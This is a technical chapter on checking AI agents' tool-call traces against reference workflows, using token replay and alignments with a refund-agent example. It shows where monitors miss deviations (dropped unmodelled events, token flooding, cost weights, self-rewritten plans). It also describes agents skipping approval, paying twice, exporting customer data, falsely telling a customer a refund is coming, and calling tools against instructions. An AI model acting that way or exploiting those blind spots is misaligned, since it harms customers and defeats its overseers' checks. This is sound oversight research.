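Fitness to the researchers' own machines distinguished failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. This is unsurprising, because the machines were built from both kinds of run. For the coding agent SWE-agent, 84.3% of the runs had failed, so the machine mostly describes unsuccessful behavior. Building the reference from successful runs alone would make it stricter for SWE-agent, where those runs used only 9 of the 25 states. It would not help on the customer-service benchmarks, where successful and failed runs produced machines with the same structure. The machines are more useful for prediction.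 A classifier that used details such as how often a run visited each state and how many errors occurred there ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one up to 94% of the time.

Even an order that appears in every run may be accidental. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026), which turns recorded runs into reusable workflows, keeps an order between two calls only if the later call uses a value that must have come from the earlier one. Otherwise it treats the order as unproven and leaves it open. In a test on travel-booking dialogues, this rule found 94.3% of 15,775 known dependencies, and 92.8% of the dependencies it reported were real. A score combining both measures was 0.94 for the rule and 0.71 for simply assuming that neighbouring calls depend on each other.

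For the refund workflow, this rule would correctly leave the eligibility and stock checks unordered, but it would also leave approval and payment unordered unless the payment request included an approval number. Data flow reveals only the order a task needs to work, and a shop requires approval first for reasons unrelated to whether the payment would go through.

El Yadouni and Li produce no workflow when the runs leave an irreversible step unclear, which is why they declined to build one for a task that combined a music service with a to-do list. *TraceAegis* (2025), by contrast, has a language model derive rules from earlier tool-call sequences and compares new runs with them, so it again leaves open whether a step was required or just customary.

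### MANTRA: testing two readings of a manual against each other

Requirements have to come from a source other than the runs, usually a document. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to generate checks from procedure manuals. They expect the model to make mistakes, so they have it formalise the same passage twice, in two different forms, and use a logic program to search for disagreements between the two versions.

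In the running example, an office worker asks for a monitor. The manual's rule is to take equipment from the warehouse if it is in stock and to order it otherwise. A language model first generates a concrete case in which a named employee asks for a particular monitor that is in stock. It then writes the checks for this case, which require the agent to call the inventory tool, assign a warehouse picker and not create a purchase order.

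Separately, the language model writes a world model of the same passage, which consists of variables, such as whether the item is in stock, the conditions that must hold before each tool call, and the changes that follow it. For example, the agent can assign a picker only if the item is in stock, and can create a purchase order only if the item is not in stock and the agent has consulted an older ordering portal.

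The system translates both into logical formulas for Z3, an SMT solver. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true, or shows that there are none. Here the values describe a possible run of at most 16 tool calls, and the solver makes two kinds of search:

- Forward: is there a run that passes all the checks but breaks a condition in the world model? If so, the checks may be too loose.
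- Backward: is there a run that the world model allows and that fails exactly one check? If so, that check may be too strict.

Either result could also mean that the world model is wrong. A language model examines the run the solver found, decides which side to repair and proposes an edit. The search then starts again.

An early version of the monitor case required both the inventory check and the picker but set no order between them. The forward search returned a run that assigned the picker first, the same kind of deviation as the late approval in T2. The repair added this formula, in which tᵢ is the tool called at step i and h is the maximum length:

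there are steps i < j < h with tᵢ = check_inventory and tⱼ = assign_warehouse_picker

One correctly ordered pair of steps satisfies the formula, so a run that assigns a picker, checks the inventory and then assigns a picker again would pass. A further forward search can detect such a run because its first step still violates the world model's condition.

Anand and colleagues generated 703 cases from six manuals. After at most five rounds of repair, 297 had passed both searches, and the researchers removed 12 of those by hand, leaving 285 (41%). The share kept varied widely by manual, with 57 of 80 cases kept from the airline manual but only 43 of 164 from a cabin-safety manual of 16,644 words with 148 tools. The airline counts are odd, because 57 cases passed the backward search but only 49 passed the forward search before it.

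They discarded the unresolved cases, which they say arose mainly from ambiguity in the manuals. This is reasonable for a benchmark, where 285 clear cases are enough. A shop checking its refunds cannot discard the ambiguous ones, so a person would have to decide what the manual means.

Agreement between the two versions doesn't prove that either is right, since the same language model could misread a sentence the same way twice. The researchers inspected every case that passed and found no shared misreading, but they did find checks that were too strict, including some that required exact wording in an argument. They do not claim to certify compliance with the manual. The search would also miss any conflict that needs more than 16 calls to appear.

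### Branches, versions and changed plans

Most procedures depend on the facts of the case. The refund net lacks a path for declined refunds. Adding a free choice between getting approval and declining after the two checks would provide one, but the net would then also accept a run that declines an eligible order or pays out on an ineligible one. To reject such runs, the reference has to use the result of the eligibility check, which a trace of activity names does not contain.

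MANTRA avoids the problem by fixing the facts before it writes the checks. *ContractEval* (2026) likewise builds a separate expected graph for each query, with only the obligations that apply to that query. The shop would then have one workflow for eligible orders and another for the rest, and the result of step b would determine which one applies.

Branches missing from the evidence are harder to deal with. El Yadouni and Li built a workflow for requesting money through a payment app, and it passed 15 of 21 held-out tests. The six failures came from a branch that the recorded runs never took, and the workflow handed those cases over instead of guessing.

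The reference workflow also has to change when the procedure or the prompt changes. When their manager agent called tools against its instructions, Fournier and colleagues gave it an explicitly empty list of tools. It still made some tool calls, so they made its instructions and the task description stricter, after which only the calculator agent used the tools. A workflow discovered from the original 290 runs would have been wrong for the new system.

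The practical remedy is to store the reference workflow with the prompt, give both a version number, and record that number in every trace. If the shop adds a fraud check on 1 March, the analyst can then check February's runs against February's workflow. Otherwise, every earlier run will appear to have skipped a step that did not exist yet. *Willful Disobedience* avoids stale rules by extracting them again for each trace, but two runs under the same prompt may then be checked against slightly different rules.

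Plans can also change for good reasons during a run. Suppose a supervisor approves a plan to refund order 4417 to the customer's card, but the payment provider reports that the card has expired. The agent proposes store credit, and the supervisor agrees. The analyst should check events before the second approval against the first plan and later events against the second plan. To do this, the analyst needs a log that contains both plans and the time of each approval.

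An unapproved revision of the agent's plan should not replace the reference workflow. If the agent can rewrite the plan whenever it departs from it, the plan will match whatever the agent does and the check will never find a deviation. The revision can still help show when the agent changed its plan.

### Who pays for the model

Writing the refund net requires two kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. The refunds manager knows that approval must come before payment, and the developer knows that the payment is a call to http_request. Someone also has to maintain the net, though the benefit may go to others, such as an auditor or a customer.

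With language models, people have less to write but still have a lot to review, especially when the model is weaker. Anand and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which produced valid cases about half the time within five rounds. In one run with Qwen3.6, an open model, only 11 of 48 cases passed within 13 rounds. For three of the six manuals, the researchers also had to build the tools and the database themselves.

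This effort makes more sense for a procedure that an agent carries out thousands of times than for a one-time task, where an approved plan takes less work. A shop with little time could start with a few rules about the steps that move money. Discovery takes the least work at the start, but someone still has to review the discovered workflow and decide which of the agent's recurring behaviors to keep.

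## How does token replay detect a deviation?

Once the shop has a Petri net it trusts, the simplest check is to run each trace through the net and find where the net doesn't allow the next step. *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior* (Rozinat and van der Aalst, 2008) describes the classic version of this method, token replay. Replay adds any missing tokens and continues, so an early deviation does not end the check.

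Replay keeps four counters: produced (p), consumed (c), missing (m) and remaining (r) tokens. For a net with one start place and one end place, like the refund net, replay works as follows.

1. Put a token in start and set p to 1. The other counters begin at 0.
2. Take the next event and find the transition with the same name.
3. If any input place of that transition is empty, add a token there by force and add 1 to m for each token added.
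4. Fire the transition. Add the number of tokens it removes to c and the number it puts out to p.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the trace runs out of events.
6. Remove one token from end and add 1 to c. If end is empty because the run stopped early, force a token there first and add 1 to m.
7. Count the tokens still in the net. This number is r.

Every token in the net was either produced or forced, and was either consumed or left over, so p + m = c + r at the end. The fitness of the trace is

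fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

Here m/c is the share of consumed tokens that were missing and that replay had to add, and r/p is the share of produced tokens that remained unconsumed. A trace with no missing or remaining tokens has a fitness of 1.

### Replaying the refund runs

T1, the refund without approval, goes through the net like this.

| Step | Forced token | Tokens afterwards | p | c | m |
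|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| begin | | start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a: look up order | | p1, p2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| b: check eligibility | | p2, p3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| c: check stock | | p3, p4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| e: issue refund | p5 | p3, p4, p6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| f: notify customer | | p3, p4, end | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| finish | | p3, p4 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Two tokens remain, so the fitness is ½(1 − 1/6) + ½(1 − 2/7), or about 0.774. The same procedure gives these results for the first four runs:

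| Trace | p | c | m | r | Missing from | Left over in | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0: conforming | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | | | 1 |
| T1: no approval | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 | p5 | p3 and p4 | 0.774 |
| T2: late approval | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | p5 | p5 | 0.875 |
| T3: two refunds | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | p5 | p6 | 0.889 |

All three faulty runs lack a token in p5, the place between approval and refund. A reviewer can tell from this that a refund was issued without an unused approval, but needs the leftover tokens to find out why. In T1, they are in p3 and p4, so both checks were complete and approval was still possible when the run ended, but it never happened. In T2, the leftover token is in p5 because the approval came after the refund. In T3, it is in p6 because a refund had no notification of its own.

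*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) gives an example in which a missing token indicates a skipped activity. That interpretation fits T1 but would be wrong for T3, where the agent got approval and then used it twice.

Even both locations together can be ambiguous. An agent that pays, gets approval and pays again leaves the trace a b c e d e f, which has the same counters, places and fitness as T3. To tell the two traces apart, the reviewer has to know which refund needed the forced token.

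Rozinat and van der Aalst applied token replay to a real log from a Dutch town hall, where only 51% of 35 cases in one complaints procedure complied fully with the model. One task lacked a token once in six cases and twice in a seventh. The log showed that staff had performed the task two or three times in those cases. The people responsible explained that the system administrator had changed these cases by hand, for example so that users could edit a case they had already completed.

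### Reading the fitness score

The fitness score is much less informative than the locations of the missing and leftover tokens. If the refund agent checks the stock twice, the second check lacks a token in p2 and leaves an extra one in p4. The counters are the same as for T3, so a harmless repeat and a double payment both score 0.889.

Skipping several steps in a row also lowers fitness only slightly more than skipping one, as Rozinat and van der Aalst point out. Suppose the agent skips both the approval and the refund, then tells the customer that the money is on its way. The trace is a b c f, with one missing token (in p6) and two left over, as in T1. Fitness falls from 0.774 to 0.733 only because replaying the shorter trace involves fewer tokens.

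A single deviation lowers fitness less in a longer workflow. If a trace skips one middle step in a workflow of n steps in strict sequence, its fitness is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.83 for six steps and 0.98 for sixty-four. The fitness is the same whether the skipped step was an approval or a greeting.

For a whole log, the formula uses the sums of the four counters over all runs, so rare deviations affect the result even less. Rozinat and van der Aalst illustrate the calculation with an invented log of 1,459 insurance claims. In 51 of them, nobody consulted an expert, although the procedure requires it for high-value claims. The fitness is still 0.995. But only 252 of the claims were high-value, so about a fifth of the claims that needed an expert did not get one. The deviation is easy to find from the token counts, because 51 tokens are left over just before the consultation and 51 are missing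 just after it.

### Events that the net lacks

T4, the run with the data export, shows a larger gap in token replay. The net has no transition for the export, x, so there is nothing to fire in step 2. Rozinat and van der Aalst remove all such events before replay begins. This reduces T4 to a b c d e f, which has a fitness of 1, so the export goes undetected.

They had a sensible reason, since logs contain error codes and status messages that no process model would include. But they also warned that removing events might cause problems in systems where people can insert extra activities into a running case, as agents often can. Rozinat and van der Aalst offer a partial remedy called log coverage, the share of events whose names appear in the model. For T4 it is 6/7, or 0.86, which at least shows that part of the trace is outside the net.

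PM4Py, a current open-source Python library for process mining, handles the problem similarly by keeping a separate map of activities that the model lacks. Its log replay function has an option to include these activities in the fitness, but the option is off by default, so T4 still scores 1 and the analyst has to look in the map to find the export.

In *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking and Process Enhancement*, Berti and van der Aalst (2020) examined a log of environmental permit applications in which 44 cases contained a document check that was not in the model. These cases had a median duration of 6.9 days, against about 20 minutes for the cases without such an activity. For an agent, any tool call that is not in the model is worth at least a quick look, because either the mapping from records to steps has a gap or the agent did something nobody planned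 for.

### Forced tokens can hide later deviations

A forced token lets the replay continue, but it can also enable steps that the net should have blocked. Process miners call this token flooding.

Suppose the refund agent performs every step twice, leaving the trace a a b b c c d d e e f f. The second look-up fires only with a forced token in start, and it puts a second token in both p1 and p2. Every later repeated step, including the second refund, therefore has the tokens it needs. Replay counts one missing token in start and one leftover token in end. The fitness is 1 − 1/15, or 0.93, which is higher than for T3, and replay flags only the second look-up, which did no harm.

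Berti and van der Aalst fix this by removing tokens that should no longer be there. The places start, p1, p3, p5, p6 and end lie on one route through the refund net, and in a conforming run they never hold more than one token between them. The same is true of the route through p2 and p4. When replay forces a token into a route that already has one, the improved method "freezes" the older token, which means it takes that token out of the net and counts it separately. In the doubled run, the second look-up freezes the tokens in p1 and p2, so the second eligibility check also needs a forced token, and so does every repeat after it. The number of missing tokens rises from one to seven. If frozen tokens count as left over, the fitness drops to 0.53.

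On real logs the effect was smaller. Berti and van der Aalst tested freezing on five logs, and the largest change in fitness was from 0.816 to 0.791, on a road-traffic log. On four of the logs, the corrected fitness matched the alignment score to three decimal places, though the two methods define fitness differently. On the fifth, the correction changed fitness only from 0.863 to 0.862, while alignments gave 0.839. PM4Py includes the correction, but it is also off by default.

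### Silent and duplicate transitions

Replay is mechanical as long as each event matches exactly one transition and every transition leaves an event. Silent transitions leave no event, so replay requires guessing whether they fired. In Rozinat and van der Aalst's version, a silent transition fires only when this helps to enable the next event. If several sequences of silent transitions would enable it, replay uses the shortest, on the assumption that it will affect the rest of the net least.

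The shortest sequence of silent transitions can be the wrong one. Suppose the shop introduces two ways to pay without approval. For small refunds, one silent transition leads from the two checks to p5. For urgent refunds, two consecutive silent transitions lead there and also produce a token for an extra step, g, in which the agent sends a report to the manager after paying. The trace a b c e g f is a correct urgent refund. But when replay reaches e, it takes the shorter route for small refunds, which produces no token for g, so it wrongly flags g as a deviation.

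Rozinat and van der Aalst acknowledge that their method can therefore report problems in a log that fits the model. They thought that searching for the best choices over a whole trace would take too much computation, and found that the heuristic worked well in most cases. The result can also depend on how the net is drawn. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) shows that adding a single silent transition can change the fitness.

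Duplicate transitions, which share an activity name, raise a similar problem. The insurance procedure, for example, sets a checkpoint at both the beginning and the end. Usually only one of the two transitions is enabled, and replay fires that one. If several are enabled, replay tries each on a copy of the net and reads ahead in the trace to see which copy gets furthest. If none is enabled, replay picks one arbitrarily. The location of the missing token then depends on that choice, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong.

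### Why analysts still use token replay

These weaknesses, and slow searches through silent transitions, led most researchers to switch to alignments, which compare a trace with complete runs of the workflow. ProM 6 dropped token replay. Berti and van der Aalst tried to revive it with a faster way of handling silent transitions. On a log of 43,809 cases, their version took 146 seconds on a laptop, while a standard alignment method took 8,427. However, another kind of alignment, based on state machines, was faster than their version on most of the smaller logs.

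Either method would be quick enough for the refund agent, which takes six steps per run. Replay is simpler. A developer can write the basic version in an afternoon, and a refunds manager can follow it with a drawing of the net and some coins. Replay also processes events in order, so a missing token shows up at the event that needed it. An agent runtime that replayed each call before executing it could therefore stop T1 before it paid the refund. Leftover tokens, however, mean little until the run is over.

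Commercial tools also use token replay. The process mining company Celonis has a conformance operator that replays cases on a Petri net with "backtracking and error repair" and can describe the violations in English, according to its documentation page *CONFORMANCE*.

A recent variant of token replay is for parties who don't want to show each other their data. For example, a customer may want to check the progress of a custom-made part while the manufacturer wants to keep its production process secret. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues, 2026) lets one party keep the trace and the other keep the net by using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

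For each event, the owner of the trace encrypts the event and the current marking and sends them to the owner of the net, who calculates the next marking and returns it, still encrypted. A program that took different paths for enabled and blocked events could leak information, so this one calculates both outcomes every time and selects between them by multiplication:

M′ = (M + Nσ) · s + (M + π + Nt) · (1 − s)

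M is the current marking, and the matrix N lists how each transition changes the number of tokens in each place. The vector t stands for the event's transition, σ for that transition plus any silent ones needed to enable it, and π for its input places. The selector s is 1 if the event can fire and 0 if it needs forced tokens.

The term π adds a token to every input place, even those that already hold one. If the refund agent skips the stock check and then gets approval, only p4 is empty, so the original method gives a count of one missing token. With the formula from Rodríguez-Flores and colleagues, the count is two, so their scores are not always comparable with those from the original method.

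In tests on six traces of 5 to 13 events, a full encrypted replay took 19 to 37 seconds per trace, compared with milliseconds for the unencrypted version. The log was small and synthetic. Rodríguez-Flores and colleagues leave token flooding to future work. Their method also requires every event name to have a counterpart in the net, so the owner of the trace could not encode the data export in T4.

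## How do alignments show which steps were skipped, added or moved?

Token replay repairs the Petri net one event at a time, so an analyst who relies on it misses the export in T4 and cannot tell T3 from a run that pays, gets approval and pays again. An alignment instead compares the trace with a complete run that the workflow allows, chosen so that the two differ as little as possible. For T1, the refund without approval, the closest run is a b c d e f:

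| Trace | a | b | c | ≫ | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Workflow** | a | b | c | d | e | f |

Each column is a move, and the symbol ≫ means that one side stays where it is.

- In a synchronous move, the trace and the workflow take the same step.
- In a log move, the trace has an event that the workflow run lacks. This is an added step.
- In a model move, the workflow run has an activity that the trace lacks. This is a skipped step, like d above.

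*FoldA* (Geurtjens and Lu, 2025) defines an alignment as a sequence of moves that meets three conditions. The upper row, without the ≫ symbols, must match the trace. The lower row, without the ≫ symbols, must be a sequence of firings from the initial to the final marking. No column may have ≫ in both rows.

Every trace has many alignments, including a useless one that skips the whole workflow and then adds the whole trace. To choose between them, the analyst assigns a cost to each kind of move. *Alignment-based conformance checking over probabilistic events* (Zheng, Papapanagiotou and Fleuriot, 2022) gives the standard cost function, which assigns 1 to a log move, 1 to a model move and 0 to a synchronous move. Model moves on silent transitions also have a cost of 0, because silent transitions don't produce events. An optimal alignment is one with the lowest total cost for its trace, which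 is 1 for T1.

### Searching for the cheapest alignment

A program finds the optimal alignment by turning the comparison into a route-planning problem. It first writes the trace as a small Petri net of its own, a chain with one transition per event. For T1 the chain has five transitions (a, b, c, e, f) and six places. The program then joins the chain to the refund net in what process miners call the synchronous product. This net keeps the places of both and has one transition for every possible move:

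- five log moves, which advance only the chain
- six model moves, which advance only the workflow
- five synchronous moves, for a, b, c, e and f, which advance both

A state of the product combines a position in the trace with a marking of the refund net. T1 has six positions and the refund net has eight reachable markings, so the product has 48 states. Each move leads from one state to another and has a cost. An optimal alignment is a path with the lowest total cost from the initial state to the state where the trace has ended and the only workflow token is in end.

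On T1, the first three moves are synchronous and have cost 0. The tokens are then in p3 and p4, and the next event is the refund, e, which the workflow cannot fire yet. The program can make a log move on e, which treats the refund as an added step, or a model move on d, which treats the approval as skipped. Either move adds 1 to the total cost. After the log move, the workflow still requires an approval and a refund, and the rest of the trace contains neither, so the total rises to 3. After the model move, e and f match and the total stays at 1.

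Most tools use the A* algorithm to avoid exploring high-cost paths. *Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) explains the method. For each state, the program adds g, the lowest cost found so far to reach that state, and h, an estimate of the remaining cost. It always continues from the state with the lowest sum. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete path the program takes from its queue has the lowest possible cost.

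For the refund net, a simple h counts the activities that remain in either the workflow or the trace but not both. At the start of T1, an approval remains in the workflow but not in the trace, so h is 1. At the blocked refund, both moves have g = 1, but h is 2 for the log move and 0 for the model move. The program follows the model move and never returns to the log move. It expands seven of the 48 states, all on the optimal path.

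A more general way to compute h uses the marking equation, which Schwanen and van der Aalst state as

M = M₀ + Nx

Here M₀ is the initial marking, M is the marking to reach, N is a matrix showing how each transition changes the number of tokens in each place, and x lists how often each transition fires. The equation ignores the order in which transitions fire. Every real path satisfies it, so the lowest cost among all x that satisfy it is no higher than the lowest cost of a real path. Linear programming, a standard method for minimising a cost under linear equations, finds such a lowest-cost x quickly.

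The equation ignores order, so it gives poor estimates when steps are in the wrong order. T2 contains exactly the six activities that the workflow requires, so matching every event once satisfies the equation at a cost of 0. But the workflow requires the approval before the refund, and the trace has the refund first, so no real path can match both with synchronous moves. The program starts with an estimate of 0 and has to try many more states before it finds that the lowest possible cost is 2.

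### What the five runs score

The usual fitness score divides the cost of the optimal alignment by the worst possible cost and subtracts the result from 1. The worst alignment is the useless one mentioned above, which matches nothing. With unit costs this gives

fitness = 1 − cost / (length of the trace + length of the shortest allowed run)

| Trace | Log moves | Model moves | Cost | Fitness | Token replay |
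|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0: conforming | | | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T1: no approval | | d | 1 | 10/11 = 0.909 | 0.774 |
| T2: late approval | one | one | 2 | 10/12 = 0.833 | 0.875 |
| T3: two refunds | e | | 1 | 12/13 = 0.923 | 0.889 |
| T4: data export | x | | 1 | 12/13 = 0.923 | 1 |

T4 no longer passes. An event that isn't in the net can only be a log move, so the result shows the export and its position, and readers don't have to check a separate list.

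In an alignment, forced tokens cannot hide later deviations either, because the workflow side is always a run that the net allows. The agent that does every step twice scored 0.93 in basic token replay, but its alignment has six log moves, one for each repeat, and a fitness of 12/18, or 0.67. Skipping two steps in a row also counts as two deviations, so the run that omits both approval and refund has a fitness of 0.8, compared with 0.909 for T1. *Scalable Alignment of Process Models and Event Logs* (Reißner, Armas-Cervantes and colleagues, 2020) adds that replay tends to overstate differences because it does not look for the smallest set of errors that would explain a trace.

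The two methods rank T1 and T2 differently. Token replay scores the late approval higher than the missing one, while alignment scores it lower, because moving a step takes two moves and omitting it takes one. A refunds manager would probably prefer token replay's ranking, but neither method measures harm. With alignment, T3 and T4 get the same score as the run that only looked at the stock twice, although one of them paid a customer twice and the other exported a customer's record. As before, a single deviation lowers the score less in a longer workflow. Skipping one step of a workflow with n steps in strict sequence gives a fitness of 1 − 1/(2n − 1), which is 0.992 for 64 steps.

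The moves are more useful than the score, and they distinguish T3 from the run in which the agent issues a refund, gets approval and issues another refund. In T3, both refunds follow the approval, and the log move falls on one of them. In the other run, the log move falls on the refund issued before the approval.

### Moved steps

T2 has two optimal alignments. In the first, the refund is an added step and a second refund is missing after the approval:

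| Trace | a | b | c | e | d | ≫ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Workflow** | a | b | c | ≫ | d | e | f |

In the second, the approval is missing before the refund and an unexpected approval follows it:

| Trace | a | b | c | ≫ | e | d | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Workflow** | a | b | c | d | e | ≫ | f |

Both alignments have a cost of 2, and both correctly describe the same six events. Neither marks a step as moved, because standard alignments have no such move, so an analyst has to infer it. If an alignment has a log move and a model move for the same activity, the step probably happened in the wrong place. The analyst can then read the first alignment as "the refund came too early" and the second as "the approval came too late".

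A log move and a model move with the same activity name don't always mean that a step was moved. Suppose a workflow repeats a check for each item in an order, and the agent checks the first item twice and the third not at all. The alignment has a log move for the extra check and a model move for the missing one, but no check was moved. The arguments of the calls would show this, since a moved check would concern the item that seems to lack one. Replaced steps also have to be inferred, from two moves with different names. If the agent issues store credit instead of a refund, the alignment has a log move for the credit next to a model move for the refund, and a reader has to decide whether the credit replaced the refund.

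A tool that returns only one alignment chooses arbitrarily between the two versions of T2, as Geurtjens and Lu point out for standard search methods. If it always breaks the tie the same way, it will report a hundred late approvals as either a hundred missing approvals or a hundred unexpected refunds, depending on the software. Reißner and colleagues distinguish methods that compute one optimal alignment from slower methods that compute all of them.

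A trace can also have many optimal alignments. The run with every step doubled has 64, because either event in each of the six pairs could be the extra one. *Technical Report with Proofs for A Full Picture in Conformance Checking* (Bär, 2025) extends A* to search for optimal alignments in a normal form, as part of a method for summarising all of them. For an audit, it would often be enough to merge the tied alignments that mean the same thing and show a reviewer those that differ in meaning.

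### Costs change the explanation

With unit costs, a missing approval counts the same as a missing email. Schwanen and van der Aalst note that some deviations may be unproblematic and others dramatic, so the cost of a move can depend on its activity. The discussion of faults below covers how to set costs by harm. The effect of these costs on the alignment itself is easy to misjudge.

Suppose the shop raises the cost of skipping the approval from 1 to 5 and leaves every other cost at 1. T1 now costs 5, because every complete run of the workflow contains an approval and the trace has none. The worst possible cost for T1 is 15, so its fitness falls from 0.909 to 0.667, as the shop wanted.

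For T2, though, the alignment with the missing approval now costs 6, and the one with the early refund still costs 2. The two are no longer tied, so the program reports an added refund and a missing refund. The fitness of T2 rises from 0.833 to 0.875 because the worst possible cost has gone up and the optimal one has not. Raising the cost of a missing approval has therefore improved the score of a run that paid without one and removed the approval from its list of deviations. For the program to report the missing approval instead, the shop would have to raise the cost of adding or skipping a refund.

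An optimal alignment explains a trace at the lowest total cost under the chosen cost function, but that explanation may not be what happened. Analysts who want to weigh deviations by severity can find the alignment with plain costs first and then apply the weights to its moves, so that the weights don't affect which explanation is chosen.

### Comparison with one gold trace

If the workflow allows only one run, the program only has to match the trace to that run. The alignment cost is then an edit distance, the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Many agent evaluations use a gold trace in this way without calling it conformance checking.

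Levenshtein distance, the best-known edit distance, also allows substitution at a cost of 1. An alignment represents a replaced step as a log move plus a model move, at a total cost of 2, unless the analyst adds a fourth kind of move that pairs two different activities. Reißner and colleagues describe the closest workflow run as the one with the smallest Levenshtein distance, but their edit operations don't include substitution either.

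A conforming run can be as far from the gold trace as a nonconforming one. The run that checks the stock first (a c b d e f) and T2 both have a distance of 2 from the gold trace a b c d e f. Against the refund net, however, the stock-first run has an alignment cost of 0, while T2 has a cost of 2.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez use a version of this distance, with chosen penalties, in the reward for training a small language model to follow procedures. Calling the right tool with different arguments adds 0.5 to the distance d. Calling a different tool, adding a call or omitting one adds 1. The reward includes the term exp(−d), which is 1 for a perfect match, 0.61 for d = 0.5, 0.37 for d = 1 and 0.14 for d = 2. This term has a weight of 0.25, the correctness of the answer has 0.25, and a separate score for following the procedure's rules has 0.5.

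Applied to the refund agent, these costs would make refunding the wrong order (0.5) a smaller error than looking at the stock twice (1), which would be a bad choice for a shop. They are more defensible for Elkoussy and Perez's training tasks, where the tools do arithmetic on whole numbers and one miscalculated value can end up in the arguments of every later call. A single gold trace also suits these tasks fairly well, since a program executes the procedure for each task and records the calls it makes. One advantage of the exponential over fitness is that it doesn't depend on length. One omitted call reduces the term to 0.37 whether the task needs three calls or seven.

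### Parallel calls

An alignment is a sequence, so it puts all steps in order, even the two checks that overlapped in the refund agent's record. This causes no problem with the refund net, which accepts the checks in either order.

Which alignment the search returns matters more when the workflow has several routes with the same steps. Suppose the shop lets the agent run the two checks in parallel for cheap orders, but requires eligibility first and stock second for expensive ones. A run with overlapping checks, written as a b c d e f, matches both routes with no skipped or added steps. Geurtjens and Lu construct an example of this kind and show that an ordinary search returns either match arbitrarily. If it returns the sequential route, a later comparison of the timing will flag the overlap as a deviation, even though the run fits the parallel route perfectly.

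Partial-order alignments leave independent steps unordered. They represent both the trace and the alignment as diagrams of which events had to come before others. This requires a log that records end times or dependencies between events.

For agents, the more serious case is a pair of steps that ran in parallel but should have run in sequence. A model can request several tool calls at once, so the refund agent might send the approval request and the payment together. If the approval happens to come first in the log, the ordinary alignment consists entirely of synchronous moves and the run scores 1. In the partial-order version, the workflow has an arrow from approval to payment and the trace has none. The moves still have zero cost, so here too an analyst has to compare the arrows to find the problem.

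Geurtjens and Lu compute partial-order alignments by unfolding the synchronous product, which builds possible runs without putting independent steps in sequence. They tested this on 485 synthetic pairs of models and logs, 13 real ones and 6 benchmark pairs. Unfolding generally kept fewer states in its queue than the standard methods but took more computing time. The traces were ordinary sequences, which made the comparison fair, but the results are therefore about search performance and give little indication of how much better the diagnoses would be on truly parallel records.

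### Uncertain events

These results assume the labels are right. When a classifier or a language model assigns them, the analyst usually keeps only the most probable one. Zheng and colleagues give an example from home care, where a sensor system rates an event as 34% likely to be answering the phone, 33% drinking from a cup and 33% spraying from a bottle. Keeping only the phone label could cause a false alarm that an old person isn't drinking enough.

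Their method keeps all the labels and lets the workflow help to choose between them. If p is the probability of a label, the moves cost

- −log p for a synchronous move
- −log p − log ε for a log move
- −log ε for a model move

The parameter ε lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the analyst trusts the labels compared with the workflow. In the worked example, the workflow expects a b c. The first event has a probability of 0.3 of being a and 0.7 of being b, and the most probable labels give the trace b b c. With ε = 0.4, the optimal alignment assigns the label a to the first event, and the trace conforms. With ε = 0.8, it assigns the label b and shows one added and one missing step.

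Reading the event as *a* costs −log 0.3. Reading it as *b* requires a log move and a model move, which together cost −log 0.7 − 2 log ε. The first reading has the lower cost when 0.3 is greater than 0.7ε², so the preferred reading switches at ε = 0.65.

This method could prevent false deviations in the refund agent's traces, for example when a payment through http_request has an ambiguous label. But suppose the step before the refund is a chat message from a colleague, and a language model gives a probability of 0.3 that it was an approval. With ε = 0.4, the optimal alignment counts it as the approval because the workflow expects one there. For an event with two possible labels, the method accepts the expected one whenever its probability exceeds ε²/(1 + ε²), which is only 14% for ε = 0.4. The more important a step is, the less an analyst should rely on the workflow's expectations to decide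 whether it happened. Raising ε raises the threshold, but only towards 50% as ε approaches 1, where the method keeps the more probable of the two labels.

The probabilities are often unknown. Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst (2020), in *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data*, handle events for which the log gives only a set of possible activities, a range of times or a mark indicating that the event may not have happened. They calculate the best and worst conformance over all the ways to resolve these uncertainties.

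The timed-out payment request fits this description. The trace is that of T0, with a fitness of 1, if the request failed, and that of T3, with a fitness of 0.923, if it went through. The scores differ by only 0.077, but the moves show that the uncertainty is about a possible second payment. Coarse timestamps have a larger effect on the score. If the approval system records only the date, a refund on the same day could be either T0, with a fitness of 1, or T2, with a fitness of 0.833.

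*Conformance Checking with Uncertainty via SMT* (2022) finds only the lower bound of such a range. It defines the task as finding the version of an uncertain trace, and the alignment for it, with the lowest cost, though several versions may tie. This assumes that the agent followed the workflow as closely as the uncertain log allows. That is sensible for estimating what probably happened when the log is noisy but has not been falsified, but an auditor would also want the upper bound on the cost.

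### Speed and long runs

Computing an alignment can be very hard in principle. Schwanen and van der Aalst analysed how the difficulty depends on the type of workflow, and found that almost no earlier research had done so. They asked whether a trace has an alignment whose total penalty for deviations is no more than a given amount.

| Type of workflow | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| safe and sound workflow nets | PSPACE-complete |
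| sound free-choice workflow nets | NP-complete |
| process trees | NP-complete |
| process trees with unique activity names | polynomial |
| process trees without parallel branches | polynomial |
| nets with a constant maximum number of tokens | polynomial |

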